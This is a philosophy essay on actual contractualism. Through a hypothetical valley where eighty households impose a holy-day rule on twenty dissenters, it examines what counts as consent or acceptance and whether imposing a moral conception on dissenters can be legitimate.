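# Imposing a moral conception on dissenters under actual contractualism, and whose values a shared rule may encode

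## Actual contractualism and the case where only some accept

Social contract theories hold that the standing of a society's rules depends on whether the people who live under them agree to them. The idea is at least as old as Protagoras and Epicurus. Thomas Hobbes revived it in its modern form in the seventeenth century, and John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant took it in different directions. David Hume thought the contract unnecessary because government's usefulness could explain why people ought to obey it. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, A. John Simmons credits Hume's criticism with pushing the contract theorists' questions to the fringes of political philosophy until H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls returned to them in the 1950s.

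According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, the basic idea of the social contract is that the agreement of everyone subject to collectively enforced arrangements shows that those arrangements are, for example, just or legitimate, or that people are obligated to comply with them. Because the justification rests on agreement, a contract theorist has to show that each person has reasons of her own to accept a law, whereas a utilitarian can defend it by the happiness it produces, whatever anyone thinks of it.

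Much then depends on what "agreement" means. It might be something real people have done, which has to be found out by observing them, or something they would do under better conditions. Most contemporary contract theorists use the second sense, and their question is hypothetical in two ways. They ask what people would agree to if asked, and the people they have in mind are idealised versions of the citizens, better informed or more impartial than the real ones.

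Thomas Porter's doctoral thesis, *John Rawls' Actual Contractualism* (2008), distinguishes actual from modal contractualism. Actual contractualism holds that political institutions and norms are just only if each person over whom they claim authority does in fact accept them, in some sense. Modal contractualism ("modal" refers to possibility and necessity) holds that justice requires institutions and norms that no one could reasonably reject. Most readers consider Rawls a modal contractualist, but Porter thinks he combines the two approaches.

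In the definition of actual contractualism, "only if" makes acceptance necessary but not sufficient, so a cruel code might still be unjust even if everyone under it accepts it. "Each person" means that acceptance by a majority is not enough. "Over whom they claim authority" limits whose acceptance counts to the people the system claims to govern, so a monastery that gives orders only to its monks does not need the acceptance of nearby villagers. "In some sense" leaves open what counts as acceptance, which could range from signing a document to holding beliefs that happen to imply the norm.

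Suppose that 100 households share a valley. Eighty of them believe that work on a weekly holy day is wrong, and they have a rule that nobody in the valley may work that day. The other twenty see nothing wrong with it and would rather bring in their hay. The eighty have a moral conception, meaning a set of views about right, wrong and the good, which someone could use to justify rules for everyone. The twenty are dissenters, people whom the rule claims to bind but who do not accept it.

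A modal contractualist asks whether the twenty dissenters in the valley could reasonably reject the rule. Perhaps they could not. If a common day of rest benefits everybody and burdens the twenty very little, their refusal may be mere stubbornness, and the rule still passes the modal test. For an actual contractualist, the refusal counts even if it is stubborn. The two tests can also give different results in the opposite case, since people sometimes accept arrangements that they could reasonably have rejected.

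### Justification and legitimacy

Porter's definition concerns justice, but much of the literature on actual consent concerns legitimacy, a word writers use in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive use from a normative one. In the descriptive use, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe in it. Weber was explaining why people obey. Actual contractualists also look at what people in fact accept, but they make a moral claim, that a norm does not bind without acceptance.

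*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) gives the most precise normative use of "legitimacy" for the present purpose. For Simmons, justifying the state means answering the anarchist by showing that some realisable type of state is morally acceptable on balance and more advantageous than any feasible way of living without one. Legitimacy is a particular state's right over particular people to be the only body that imposes binding duties on them, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they don't.

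The valley's rule could be justified without being legitimate. It may spare tired farmhands and animals, and it may make the valley a better place. In Simmons's view, these benefits do not by themselves give the eighty a right to the obedience of the twenty, just as a business does not acquire a right to have you as a client by being useful.

### Two forms of the test

Actual contractualists can say two things about the valley. Jeremy Waldron (1987), in *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism*, traces liberalism to the thesis that a social and political order is illegitimate unless it has the consent of all those who have to live under it. Waldron allows for a hypothetical reading of "consent", but if the consent must be actual, this is the universal form of the test, and a single refusal by anyone the system claims to bind makes the whole system illegitimate.

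On Simmons's account, legitimacy is relational. If it is a right held against particular people, and if it arises from dealings with those people (for Locke, their consent), then a state may have legitimacy over one person but not over that person's neighbour. Simmons writes that legitimacy may be "complete or partial" overall, but towards any one individual it is all or nothing.

Let *B* be the set of people a system claims to bind, and *A* the subset who accept it. On the universal form, the system is legitimate only if *A* = *B*. On the relational form, it is legitimate towards a person *p* in *B* if and only if *p* is in *A*. (Simmons would add that the system must not be immoral, since on this Lockean view consent to an immoral arrangement binds nobody.) Acceptance is partial when *A* contains some but not all members of *B*.

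In the valley, *B* has 100 households and *A* has 80. On the universal form, the rule is illegitimate, even towards the 80 households that believe in it. On the relational form, it is legitimate towards those 80 and illegitimate towards the other 20.

This also matters to the eighty households that accept the rule. Suppose a farmer from one of them slips out to mend a fence on the holy day. On the relational form, she breaks a rule that has a rightful claim on her. On the universal form, the rule has no such claim for as long as the eighty impose it on the whole valley, although she may still have broken a promise to her neighbours or gone against her own conscience. That seems a strange result, and it seems stranger if 99 households accept the rule and one does not, because one household's refusal then cancels the rule for everybody.

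A defender of the universal form can fairly reply that the holdout defeats only a claim to rule the whole valley. If the willing households claim authority only over themselves, *B* shrinks to match *A*, and the rule passes. So the two forms agree about any system that claims authority only over those who accept it, and disagree about systems that claim more. The relational form seems more useful for those systems, because it shows whom the system wrongs as well as that something is wrong.

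Under either form, many political arrangements are illegitimate. Simmons concludes that no existing state is legitimate towards even a majority of its subjects. But illegitimate states still differ in how many people's rights they violate and how badly, and some do enough good to deserve support. Waldron also allows for degrees within the universal form, since he holds that an order is less unfree if one can at least imagine people consenting to it.

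Simmons mentions a less demanding conception, which Harry Brighouse has described as widely shared among liberals, on which a state must meet a hypothetical standard and have the free consent of at least a majority of its subjects. Eighty households in a hundred would easily satisfy the consent requirement. But this conception is no longer actual contractualism in Porter's sense, and it gives the other twenty no protection that depends on their own acceptance.

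### What the eighty can do

If the eighty take the test seriously, they can win the twenty over, stop claiming authority over them, or change the rule.

If the eighty win over the twenty, *A* grows until it matches *B*. The eighty may argue, set an example, and invite their neighbours to supper on the holy day, but they may not simply pressure the twenty until they give in. Simmons objects to any account of legitimacy on which a state could create its own legitimacy by indoctrination, and he insists that consent binds only when it is free and informed.

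Withdrawing the claim shrinks *B* instead. The eighty continue to rest and hold one another to it, with fines if they like, but leave the twenty to work on their hay. Actual contractualism allows the observant community to be strict. Simmons accepts that highly restrictive religious orders could be perfectly legitimate societies, given the free and informed consent of all their members. The view lets a group demand a great deal of those who accept its demands, but strictly limits imposing those demands on anyone else.

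Withdrawal does not always work, however. Suppose one sluice gate feeds every field in the valley, and somebody must decide whether it stays open on the holy day. The decision applies to all 100 households, so the eighty cannot close the gate for themselves and leave it open for the rest.

The remaining option is to change the rule. The households might agree that nobody may make anyone else work on the holy day, or that someone will set the gate the evening before and nobody will touch it until the day is over. Waldron describes the general strategy as a search for interests and beliefs that people share underneath their different ideals, such as basic needs and common assumptions about how the world works.

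The search can fail, Waldron admits, because some people hold commitments so fervent that they cannot pursue them without trying to impose them on others. Suppose the eighty believe that anyone in the valley who works on the holy day profanes it. Then they do not accept a rule that leaves each household free to choose, and they become dissenters too. Waldron sees little prospect of a social order that could accommodate both sides of a dispute about imposition itself. He thinks liberals should concede that their conception of politics will appeal only to people who hold their own ideals in a certain spirit, and that liberals have more real enemies than they usually admit.

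An actual contractualist might answer that leaving the twenty alone is just what remains when nobody has authority over anybody, and so is not a norm that needs the eighty's acceptance. But it still requires the eighty not to interfere with the twenty. Locke could say that natural law, which binds people whether or not they accept it, already imposes this requirement. A theorist who recognises no such law needs another source for it.

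### Three things "imposing" can mean

Suppose the eighty do none of this and apply the rule to the twenty anyway. They might be doing any of three things, and a moral case for one does not by itself justify the others.

Some of the eighty might use force, for example by locking up a neighbour's plough on the morning of the holy day. This is permissible if it doesn't wrong the neighbour, but its being permissible would not show that she had a duty to hand the plough over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes an army occupying a territory after a just war. The army may be morally justified in coercing the inhabitants, while the inhabitants owe it no obedience and may be justified in trying to escape. Waldron finds the same structure in Hobbes, whose sovereign rightfully puts rebels to death although they have no obligation to submit or to stop plotting their escape.

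The eighty might claim authority. They tell the neighbour that she must rest because the valley's rule requires it, and they take that to give her a duty she did not have before. Such a duty usually does not depend on the merits of the command, so she must obey because of who issued it, even if she thinks it foolish. Ordinary states make this claim, which goes further than claiming a permission to use force. Simmons remarks that zookeepers may have a right to control the animals by force, but a state asks its subjects to obey.

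Consent also affects force and authority differently. A patient who agrees to an operation permits the surgeon to cut, but she does not oblige herself to go through with it. Waldron adds the case of an accident victim who arrives unconscious. If she would have agreed to the operation, the surgeon may well be entitled to go ahead without asking. There are limits, since nobody may use her as a punching bag on the ground that she would have agreed to spar. Still, what she would have agreed to makes some difference to what others may do to her. Waldron argues that it makes no difference to what she is obliged to do, because she has not actually promised anything.

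If that is right, a theorist could require actual acceptance for authority but something weaker for force. The modal contractualist's argument that the twenty could not reasonably reject the day of rest might then justify the eighty in locking up the plough without giving them authority over the twenty. What the verdict "illegitimate" implies also depends on who uses it. Waldron uses legitimacy for the permissibility of enforcement, so in his sense the verdict means that the eighty may not lock up the plough. For Simmons, legitimacy is a bundle of rights to command, to receive obedience and to coerce, and someone who lacks the bundle may still be justified in a particular use of force.

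Finally, the eighty might blame the neighbour. They leave the plough alone and issue no orders, but they treat her as a wrongdoer who owes them an apology. This is fitting only if she violated a requirement that applied to her and they have the standing to call her to account for it. A low opinion of her conduct is not enough. Blame requires neither force nor authority. Reproach usually involves no force, and nobody needs a right to rule in order to blame a man for an unprovoked assault, because the duty he violated did not come from anyone's command.

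The eighty are likely to resist the whole test here. They think that work on the holy day was wrong before the valley had a rule against it, and that in blaming the neighbour they impose nothing of their own. If actual contractualism is a view about political institutions only, it leaves them free to think as badly of the twenty as they please. Some contract theorists apply the idea of a contract to morality as well. David Gauthier, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, doubts that a theory of morals can serve any useful purpose unless it shows that each individual's own reason endorses the duties it recommends. Gauthier does not require people's actual agreement, but an actual contractualist could make a parallel demand and hold that a moral norm, like a law, binds only those who accept it. The eighty would then need the neighbour to accept the norm before they could blame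 her for breaking it, even if they did nothing to stop her ploughing.

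## What counts as accepting a moral conception

Whether the valley has twenty dissenters depends on what it takes to accept a rule. Sixteen of the twenty households clearly dissent. They spoke against the rule when the eighty proposed it, and none of their other beliefs support it. The other four are harder to classify. The Ashes have said nothing about the rule since the eighty announced it. The Birches work on the holy day and pay the fine each time without protest. The Coles believe that everyone ought to rest that day, but they don't think anyone may enforce it. The Dales see nothing wrong with working that day, but they haven't noticed that some of their other beliefs together entail the rule.

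An actual contractualist has to say which of these households accept the rule, and the answer changes the size of *A*, the set of those who accept it.

### Express consent

A household consents expressly when it openly declares its consent, for example by signing a document or swearing an oath. Suppose thirty of the eighty observant households signed a charter when the valley adopted the rule. The other fifty arrived or inherited their farms later, and keep the holy day devoutly but never signed anything. If only express consent counts, *A* has thirty members, and the fifty devout households are dissenters along with the twenty.

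Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the consenter may act. The consenter gives this right by expressing an intention to do so, and takes on an obligation not to interfere. Consent mainly authorises another person's action, whereas a promise mainly obliges the promiser to do something. A father who consents to his daughter's marriage authorises her to marry and is obliged to her not to interfere.

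Consent in this sense must be intentional, knowing and voluntary. A direct threat of serious violence defeats it, although Hobbes thought covenants made out of fear could bind. Consent need not be sincere. A farmer who signed the charter only to please his father-in-law has consented, because consent is an act. Simmons distinguishes this act from an attitude of approval, which people also sometimes call "consent". The fifty devout households approve, but they have not consented because they never performed the act.

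### Locke's roads and Hume's ship

Few people declare their consent to a government, so a theory that requires everyone's consent needs a less demanding kind. Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), holds that anyone who enjoys the use of any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as that use lasts. Owning land counts, and so does taking a lodging for a week, travelling freely on the highway or, in effect, just being in the territory.

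Locke argues that the people who formed the commonwealth placed their land under its jurisdiction along with themselves, since it would be contradictory to join a society to protect property and exempt one's own property from its laws. Whoever later inherits, buys or uses that land takes it on the same condition.

Tacit consent, however, has weaker effects than express consent. A landowner who has consented only tacitly may sell the land and join another commonwealth, whereas someone who has expressly joined remains a subject permanently, unless the government dissolves or a public act ends the membership. Foreigners who spend their whole lives in a country must obey its laws, but Locke says that only an express promise makes them members.

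If the valley counts as a commonwealth, all 100 households, including the sixteen who argued against the rule, have tacitly consented to obey it, and so has a pedlar walking through on the road.

Hume objects in *Of the Original Contract* that people can give this kind of consent only where they think the matter depends on their choice. Those born under an established government usually think they owe it allegiance by birth, so their staying does not show that they chose it. Hume adds that many people could not leave anyway. A poor peasant or artisan may know no foreign language and live from day to day on small wages. Hume compares such a person to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and could leave only by leaping into the sea and drowning. The man does not, Hume argues, freely consent to the captain's rule by remaining aboard.

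The ship example shows that staying is poor evidence of consent when leaving would be ruinous, but not that residence can never express consent. Hume allows that a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws comes closest to giving tacit consent. A family that bought a farm in the valley last year, knowing about the holy day, resembles Hume's foreigner more than the sleeping man, so Locke is wrong to treat the family and the sleeping man alike.

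Eric Mack, in *The Obligation to Obey Legislation and Its Radical Limits*, doubts that consent contributes anything to Locke's argument. Suppose Bea undresses while visiting Abe's house, and Abe tells her to dress if she wants to stay. Bea has to comply because it is Abe's house, whether or not she consents to his authority over guests. Likewise, if a commonwealth has jurisdiction over its land, that jurisdiction explains why residents must obey. Their ancestors' agreement then binds them, which Locke denies is possible.

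Mack also points out that if presence is consent, every government in history has had the consent of everyone in its territory. Simmons partly defends Locke by arguing that a tyrant's subjects do consent, but that their consent does not bind them, just as a promise to help a friend commit murder would not. Locke then does not have to approve of tyrants, but the tyrant's opponents still count as consenting.

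### When silence is consent

Simmons holds that tacit consent exists, but that it is a way of expressing consent, and observers may not infer it regardless of what the person intended. For example, a chairman tells a company's board that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have consented to the change by staying silent and must attend on Tuesday.

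Simmons sets five conditions for treating silence as consent. The person must be aware that the situation calls for consent or refusal. She must have a reasonable period in which to object and know how to do it. It must be clear to her when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and it must not have extremely bad consequences for her. If a chairman tells people to object by cutting off an arm at the elbow, their silence isn't consent. If they are only nervous about speaking to him, or afraid that he won't give them a lift to the station, it still is.

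Whether the Ashes consented depends on the circumstances of their silence. If they sat in the hall when the eighty asked for objections, and could have objected while risking only a few cold looks, they accepted the rule, whatever they privately think of it. If they read about it on the church door and shrugged, they did not accept it. If objectors lose their turn at the mill, nobody can tell whether the Ashes' silence meant acceptance.

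The valley might try to make residence a real sign of consent by giving every young adult a formal choice to stay or go. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens saying that they offer this choice, and that those who stay have agreed to obey. Joseph Tussman defends such a procedure, arguing that an unpleasant alternative does not make a choice involuntary. Simmons replies that even if the state paid for the move, people could not take home, family and friends with them. Losing these may be a small disaster, in which case staying fails the condition about bad consequences.

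Simmons may still be too strict in requiring intention. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors usually go in to enjoy themselves and don't intend to take on an obligation. Under Raz's own definition, a person consents by doing something in the belief that it will change what another may or must do, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it that way. So a family that knows how the valley interprets moving in could consent while wanting only the farm, much as someone might by knowingly clicking through terms of service.

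Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that a person has actually consented. This reading is more attractive than treating consent as automatic, because the sixteen can rebut the presumption by speaking up. But the presumption is fair to the Ashes only if they could also have spoken up safely, so Simmons's conditions about the ease and consequences of objecting are still needed.

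### Going along with it

The Birches acquiesce, meaning that they put up with the rule without protest or resistance. Hume gives an example of people who acquiesce without consenting. A usurper banishes the lawful prince and rules for ten or a dozen years, with troops so well disciplined that nobody rebels or even murmurs. The people detest him throughout, and they receive their prince with joy when he returns.

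The Birches' payments are just as hard to interpret, though nobody has threatened them with troops. They may think they deserve the fine, want to avoid a quarrel, or consider the fine a low price for a day's haymaking. If acquiescence counted as acceptance, *A* would have 82 members, the eighty plus the Ashes and the Birches, and anyone could enlarge it by making protest harder.

Acquiescence might matter in another way. Simmons considers someone who joins a baseball game without agreeing to follow the umpire's decisions. She may have to follow them anyway, because she has taken part in the game and benefited from it. If the Birches enjoy the quiet of the holy day, perhaps they too owe their neighbours something. But they would owe it as a matter of fairness, and so could a household that rejects the rule outright.

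### Endorsement and unnoticed commitments

People usually come to believe a moral conception rather than consent to it. A person sincerely endorses a rule when she judges it to be right and means to guide her conduct by it, and in this sense all eighty observant households accept the holy day. Yet they may not have consented to it, under Hume's first objection to Locke. Hume observes that subjects willingly accept a prince because they think he already has a title, and do not imagine that their acceptance gives him one. The eighty households similarly think the holy day binds them whatever they choose. An actual contractualist who relies on endorsement must tell them that the rule would no longer bind them if they stopped believing in it, which they would deny.

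Endorsement is less stable than consent. If a farmer loses his faith in the autumn, he no longer endorses the rule, although any promise he made in the spring still stands. Endorsement can also have bad causes. Simmons mentions a housewife who feels obliged to wait on her husband hand and foot, and a brainwashed prisoner who feels exactly the obligations his tormentors insisted on. A theorist who counts endorsement as acceptance has to say something about how people came to it.

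The Coles agree that everyone ought to rest on the holy day, but they do not accept that the valley may enforce this. So 81 households accept the moral norm, but only 80 accept an enforceable rule. If a Cole ploughs that day, her neighbours can reproach her by a standard she accepts, but she has not accepted their right to fine her.

If the Dales accept the rule at all, they do so only in the sense that their beliefs imply it. Suppose they believe that everyone must give farmhands and animals one full day of rest a week, and that people must do whatever is needed to meet such a duty. They also believe that, because the farms share workers and teams, this is possible only if all the farms stop on the same day, and that the others will stop only on the holy day. Together, these beliefs imply that everyone must stop on the holy day.

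One reason to count the Dales as accepting the moral conception is that their neighbours could argue for the rule entirely from the Dales' own beliefs. But when people see where their beliefs lead, they sometimes give up one of them. The Dales may decide that half a day is enough rest. Until somebody shows them the argument, there may be no fact about whether they would accept the rule or give up a belief. And even if they would have accepted the rule, that alone does not oblige them to obey it, for the same reason that applies to Waldron's accident victim.

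### Harman's implicit agreement

Gilbert Harman developed a modern notion of acceptance that requires no explicit act. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), a Spanish translation of his 1975 article *Moral Relativism Defended*, he argues that morality arises from implicit agreement. A group has such an agreement when each member intends to follow some plan or set of principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. Harman counts habits and dispositions as intentions, so a person can be party to the agreement without being very aware of it. Members of an orchestra, for example, can often recognise what would violate their shared understanding without being able to state it.

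This notion is thin because it drops much of what Simmons requires. People agree for as long as they have the intentions, so there is no moment of agreeing. Pressure does not automatically invalidate the agreement either. Harman says that the principle against coerced agreements concerns agreement as a kind of ritual, and is itself part of what people implicitly agree on. If the Ashes have drifted into resting when their neighbours rest, and expect their neighbours to do the same, they are parties to the agreement even if nobody ever asked them.

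Unequal power shapes the terms of a moral agreement. Harman thinks that people reach the agreement by implicit bargaining, which would explain why most of them think harming someone is worse than refusing to help. Rich and poor, strong and weak all gain from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would have to give most of the help under a strong duty to help. Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, reports an objection by Christopher New. A strong but poor man gains little if a weak but rich man agrees not to harm him, and by agreeing to the same rule he gives up the chance to take the rich man's wealth. So even a rule against harm may not appeal to everyone.

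Harman accepts that some people are not party to the agreement. He imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect only the "family" and has been assigned to kill a bank manager. We can call this man a criminal and send the police after him. But Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill the manager, because that would imply that our moral considerations carry some weight with him.

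The thesis covers only judgments about what a person ought to do or was wrong to do. It does not cover the judgment that an institution is unjust, so it is not a theory of legitimacy. In the valley, it would rule out the eighty telling the sixteen that they ought to have rested, but it would not by itself rule out using force against them. The agreement might or might not limit how its members treat outsiders.

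Lomasky thinks Harman has mistaken a pointless remark for a meaningless one. Telling the killer that he ought not to kill is useless because he won't listen, but saying it about him to someone else makes sense. If Lomasky is right, the eighty can say among themselves that the sixteen did wrong, and Harman's examples do not show that moral requirements depend on acceptance.

*Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, an encyclopedia entry, reports Harman's view that a moral demand applies to an agent only if she accepts it or rejects it only out of ignorance. The Dales could meet that condition. But unnoticed implications can also undermine a rule that everybody accepts. Harman describes a society where everybody, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, although other parts of their shared understanding, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that slaves are less than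 human hides the conflict. By that society's own agreement, the owners ought to free their slaves. If the Dales' unnoticed beliefs count in favour of the holy day, any beliefs among the eighty that imply they should leave their neighbours alone must count against enforcing it.

Jussi Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, classes Harman's theory as an "actualist" form of contractualism and objects that it leaves gaps. People disagree about abortion, so on this theory abortion would be neither right nor wrong. Harman can answer that the agreement concerns intentions rather than verdicts, and that people who share it may still dispute what it implies. This answer works only if the two sides of the abortion debate share enough to settle the question.

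### Accepting a conception, a rule, an authority or a procedure

A household might accept the whole religious conception behind the holy day, or only the rule that nobody works on it. It might accept a valley council's authority to make such rules, or a procedure for deciding them, such as a majority vote. Accepting one of these does not commit the household to the others.

If the Dales come to accept the rule, they will do so for the sake of farmhands and animals, and be no more religious than before. Conversely, a devout household might accept the whole conception and conclude that it requires only believers to rest.

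Someone who accepts an authority may obey a rule she disagrees with. The Birches, for example, may believe that the council is entitled to set fines but is wrong about the holy day. A household could also keep the holy day out of conviction while denying that any council has a say in it.

Accepting a procedure can likewise commit people to results they voted against. Locke thinks that whoever joins a political society has already agreed to let the majority decide. But such agreements have limits, and a household might be willing to vote on the sluice gate but not on how to worship. Voting is also weak evidence that someone accepts the procedure. John Plamenatz held that whoever takes part in a free election consents to the authority of the winner. Simmons replies that the average voter doesn't intend to consent to anything, and that a vote normally expresses approval at most. A household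 may vote against the holy day simply because the vote will take place whether or not the household takes part.

So when a theorist says everyone accepts a system, it matters what they accept. General agreement on a council or a voting rule is probably easier to find than agreement on the holy day, but that agreement supports the holy day only if it covers rules of that kind.

### Too little dissent or too much

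*A* has from 30 to 100 members depending on what counts as acceptance, although nobody in the valley has changed their mind or behaviour. If residence is enough, the rule passes even the universal form of the test, on which a single refusal makes the whole system illegitimate, but only because a household cannot refuse without leaving the valley. A rule that the twenty must work for the eighty without pay would pass the same test. Simmons thinks consent theory appeals to people because it protects them from acquiring political obligations unknowingly or against their will, and treating residence as consent removes that protection.

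If acceptance must be a knowing and voluntary act, very few norms are accepted by everyone, which is why Simmons thinks consent binds so few citizens of modern states. If sincere endorsement were required instead, the fifty devout households that never signed would count as accepting, but acceptance would still not be unanimous. Harman's hired killer does not endorse the prohibition of murder, so if the test applies to moral norms as well as to institutions, even that prohibition fails it.

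A theorist could reduce the problem by letting what counts as acceptance depend on what the eighty want to do. If they want to claim authority over a household, it seems reasonable to require an act by which the household knowingly took on a duty to obey. If they want to blame the household, its endorsement of the standard might be enough. This gives sensible answers about most of the four difficult households, but it does not help with the other sixteen, who have signed nothing, objected when they had the chance, and hold no beliefs that commit them to the rule. They would count as accepting it only if living there counted as consent.

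## The ideal that no one be bound by norms she does not accept

An actual contractualist thinks that the refusal of these sixteen households matters even if they are wrong about the holy day. This thought rests on the ideal that each person be bound only by norms she accepts. The ideal can fairly be called individualistic because it concerns each person separately.

The ideal is that for every person *p* and every norm *n*, *n* binds *p* only if *p* accepts *n*. This fits the relational form of the test better than the universal form, because the twenty's refusal is no reason to release the eighty from the norm. The ideal concerns only what people have a duty to do, not when others may use force.

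The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin held an ideal very like this one. Shadd (2016), in *Why Nothing Is Justified by Justificatory Liberalism*, quotes his definition of freedom as every adult's right "to seek no other sanction for their acts than their own conscience" and reason. Bakunin thought people were responsible first to themselves, and then to the society they had voluntarily accepted.

### What the ideal does not imply

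The individualistic ideal requires that a person accept any norm that binds her, whomever the norm benefits. It differs from egoism, the view that each person should pursue her own interests, and someone who holds the ideal can be as selfless as anybody. A nun who accepts a rule of poverty, obedience and night prayer satisfies it, although she gives up nearly everything she might have wanted for herself.

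The ideal also does not imply that only individuals matter. One of the eighty may believe that the valley's church and old woods have value beyond anything they do for people, and still think that she cannot bind her neighbours to protect them without their acceptance. Utilitarians usually care only about individuals, yet reject the ideal. Waldron observes that utilitarianism is individualist in its hedonism and counts a beggar's suffering for as much as a king's. But utilitarians add up gains and losses across people, so someone who loses a great deal may have no reason to accept the result.

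People most often confuse the ideal with moral relativism. Harman thinks whether a person ought to do something depends on the agreement she is party to. Someone who holds the individualistic ideal may reject that entirely. She can believe that the twenty are mistaken about the holy day, and that the ideal is true whatever anyone has agreed to. In *Toleration a Political or Moral Question*, Bernard Williams points out that toleration in the strict sense means permitting practices one strongly disapproves of. Sceptics and indifferent people aren't tolerant in this sense, because they no longer disapprove. Scanlon similarly thinks, in *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, that people can fully respect each other and still disagree, as long as they accept limits on how they pursue the disagreement.

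### From natural freedom to acceptance

The traditional argument for the ideal is that people are naturally free and equal, and no one has natural authority over another person's judgment, so authority over a person must come from that person.

Natural equality, which Locke also assumes when he argues for government by consent, means that nobody is born another person's subject, not that people are equally strong or intelligent. Waldron argues that people invent government and take it upon themselves for reasons, so it is not perverse to step back from a social order and ask whether one would choose it. He compares a good society's constitution to a club's charter, which the founding members design for the purposes that brought them together.

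Children are the obvious exception, since parents have authority over infants, who have not accepted any norms. The usual answer is that parents hold this authority temporarily and for the child's sake, so it gives no adult a claim to rule another.

The premise about judgment faces a harder challenge, because some people judge much better than others. A doctor may know far better than her patient whether he needs an operation, but she must not operate if he competently refuses. Her knowledge gives him a reason to believe her rather than a duty to obey. Edmund Burke, whom Waldron quotes, feared leaving each person to live on his "own private stock of reason", because he thought that stock was small and that people would do better to draw on the accumulated wisdom of nations and ages. He may well be right, but a farmer among the sixteen can draw on the valley's inherited wisdom and still decide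 that it is sound about crop rotation and unsound about the holy day. To show that she must obey, Burke would have to show that somebody else is entitled to make that decision for her.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. If nobody has authority by nature, whoever has it must have acquired it, but perhaps not from the person under it. The baseball player who enjoys the game without agreeing to anything may owe it to the others to follow the umpire. Perhaps people also have a duty to support a fair arrangement that keeps the peace. So the argument also needs the premise that only a person's own acceptance can give someone else authority over her.

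Waldron offers some support for this in explaining why consent makes a moral difference. People need control over what happens to them, and they also gain a great deal by dealing with one another. If each person has the power to permit what others would otherwise have no right to do, she can have those gains without giving up that control. I think this is the best reason for caring about actual acceptance. It supports giving people the power to authorise others, but it does not prove that nobody can acquire authority in another way.

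The argument also supports only part of the ideal, because it concerns authority, while the ideal covers every norm. Locke could accept every step and still hold that natural law forbids murder even to people who reject that law. To extend the ideal from authority to morality, a theorist needs something like Gauthier's view that a duty must be endorsed by each individual's reason.

### Waldron's liberalism and Gauthier's individuals

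Waldron places a similar ideal at the foundation of liberalism. He thinks liberals' respect for individual agency commits them to making every aspect of society acceptable, or capable of being made acceptable, to "every last individual". He traces this commitment to the Enlightenment, when people who had come to believe that an individual mind could understand nature wanted to understand society the same way, and lost patience with tradition and mystery as reasons to obey. If nobody can justify the social order to some individual, Waldron writes, then as far as that individual is concerned it has established no claim to his allegiance.

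The phrase "capable of being made acceptable" allows for modal contractualism, so Waldron's formula is wider than the individualistic ideal. But he also explains what people lose when others impose a rule without their agreement. Suppose a court makes a farmer deliver the grain she contracted to sell, and the eighty make her neighbour stop ploughing on the holy day. Officials may treat both women the same way. But the farmer chose to restrict herself, and a conception of freedom that excluded such choices would be a poor one. The eighty, however, have overridden her neighbour's capacity to decide for herself how to restrain her conduct to live with others.

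Waldron applies the ideal to people as they actually think and feel. He contrasts this with Hegel's view that individuals find their liberation in duty and that the state makes freedom actual. If a person's true self consists partly of her community's order, she cannot seriously ask whether she accepts that order, and her doubts count as a sign that she has lost touch with herself. Because Waldron's concern is with what people actually think, the eighty cannot satisfy the ideal by claiming that their neighbour's true self observes the holy day.

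Gauthier also imagines a society of individuals, but he starts from their aims rather than their freedom. Each person has her own concerns and needs a reason connected with them to accept the constraints of living with others. This makes the demand for acceptance easier to explain to someone who doesn't already care about freedom, but it also makes a person's protection depend on what others gain by restraining themselves. If the eighty would lose nothing by ignoring a destitute household, Gauthier's approach gives them less reason to seek its acceptance than Waldron's does.

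### Why should mistaken people have a say?

Suppose one of the eighty believes that her neighbours' salvation depends on keeping the holy day. Nagel (1987), in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, asks why someone like her should let the acceptance of people she thinks mistaken limit how she uses political power, as liberals want her to. She may accept impartiality between her neighbours' interests and her own, but impartiality between a true conception of the good and a false one looks more like betraying the true one. In her view, justice may consist in giving everyone the best possible chance of salvation.

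Nagel defends the modal requirement that nobody should impose arrangements on others on grounds they could reasonably reject. The challenge is more serious for an actual contractualist, who counts even unreasonable refusals.

Nagel's answer begins with what he calls higher-order impartiality. Ordinary impartiality requires people to take account of one another's interests, and higher-order impartiality also applies to their disagreements about what is good for people and what they owe each other. He admits that this can look like a sham, because liberals who say that the state should not enforce contested views about pornography often see nothing wrong with it themselves. But he points out that the American Civil Liberties Union defended the right of Nazis to demonstrate in Skokie, although most of its supporters presumably thought the demonstration wrong.

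To see what higher-order impartiality involves, imagine a Catholic who wants to restrict Protestant worship and asks himself how he would like the same treatment. The answer depends on how he describes the treatment. Nagel lists five descriptions:

- preventing people from endangering their own and others' souls
- promoting the true faith
- promoting the Catholic faith
- preventing people from practising their religion
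- preventing people from doing something they want to do

Protestants would deny that the restriction saves anyone or promotes the true faith. Everyone can agree that it stops people from doing what they want, but many reasonable people think the value of satisfying a desire depends on what the desire is for. Nagel therefore prefers to describe the Catholic as preventing people from practising their religion. All sides can agree that this is happening and might give it similar weight. But the Catholic can reply that how bad it is depends on whether the religion is true.

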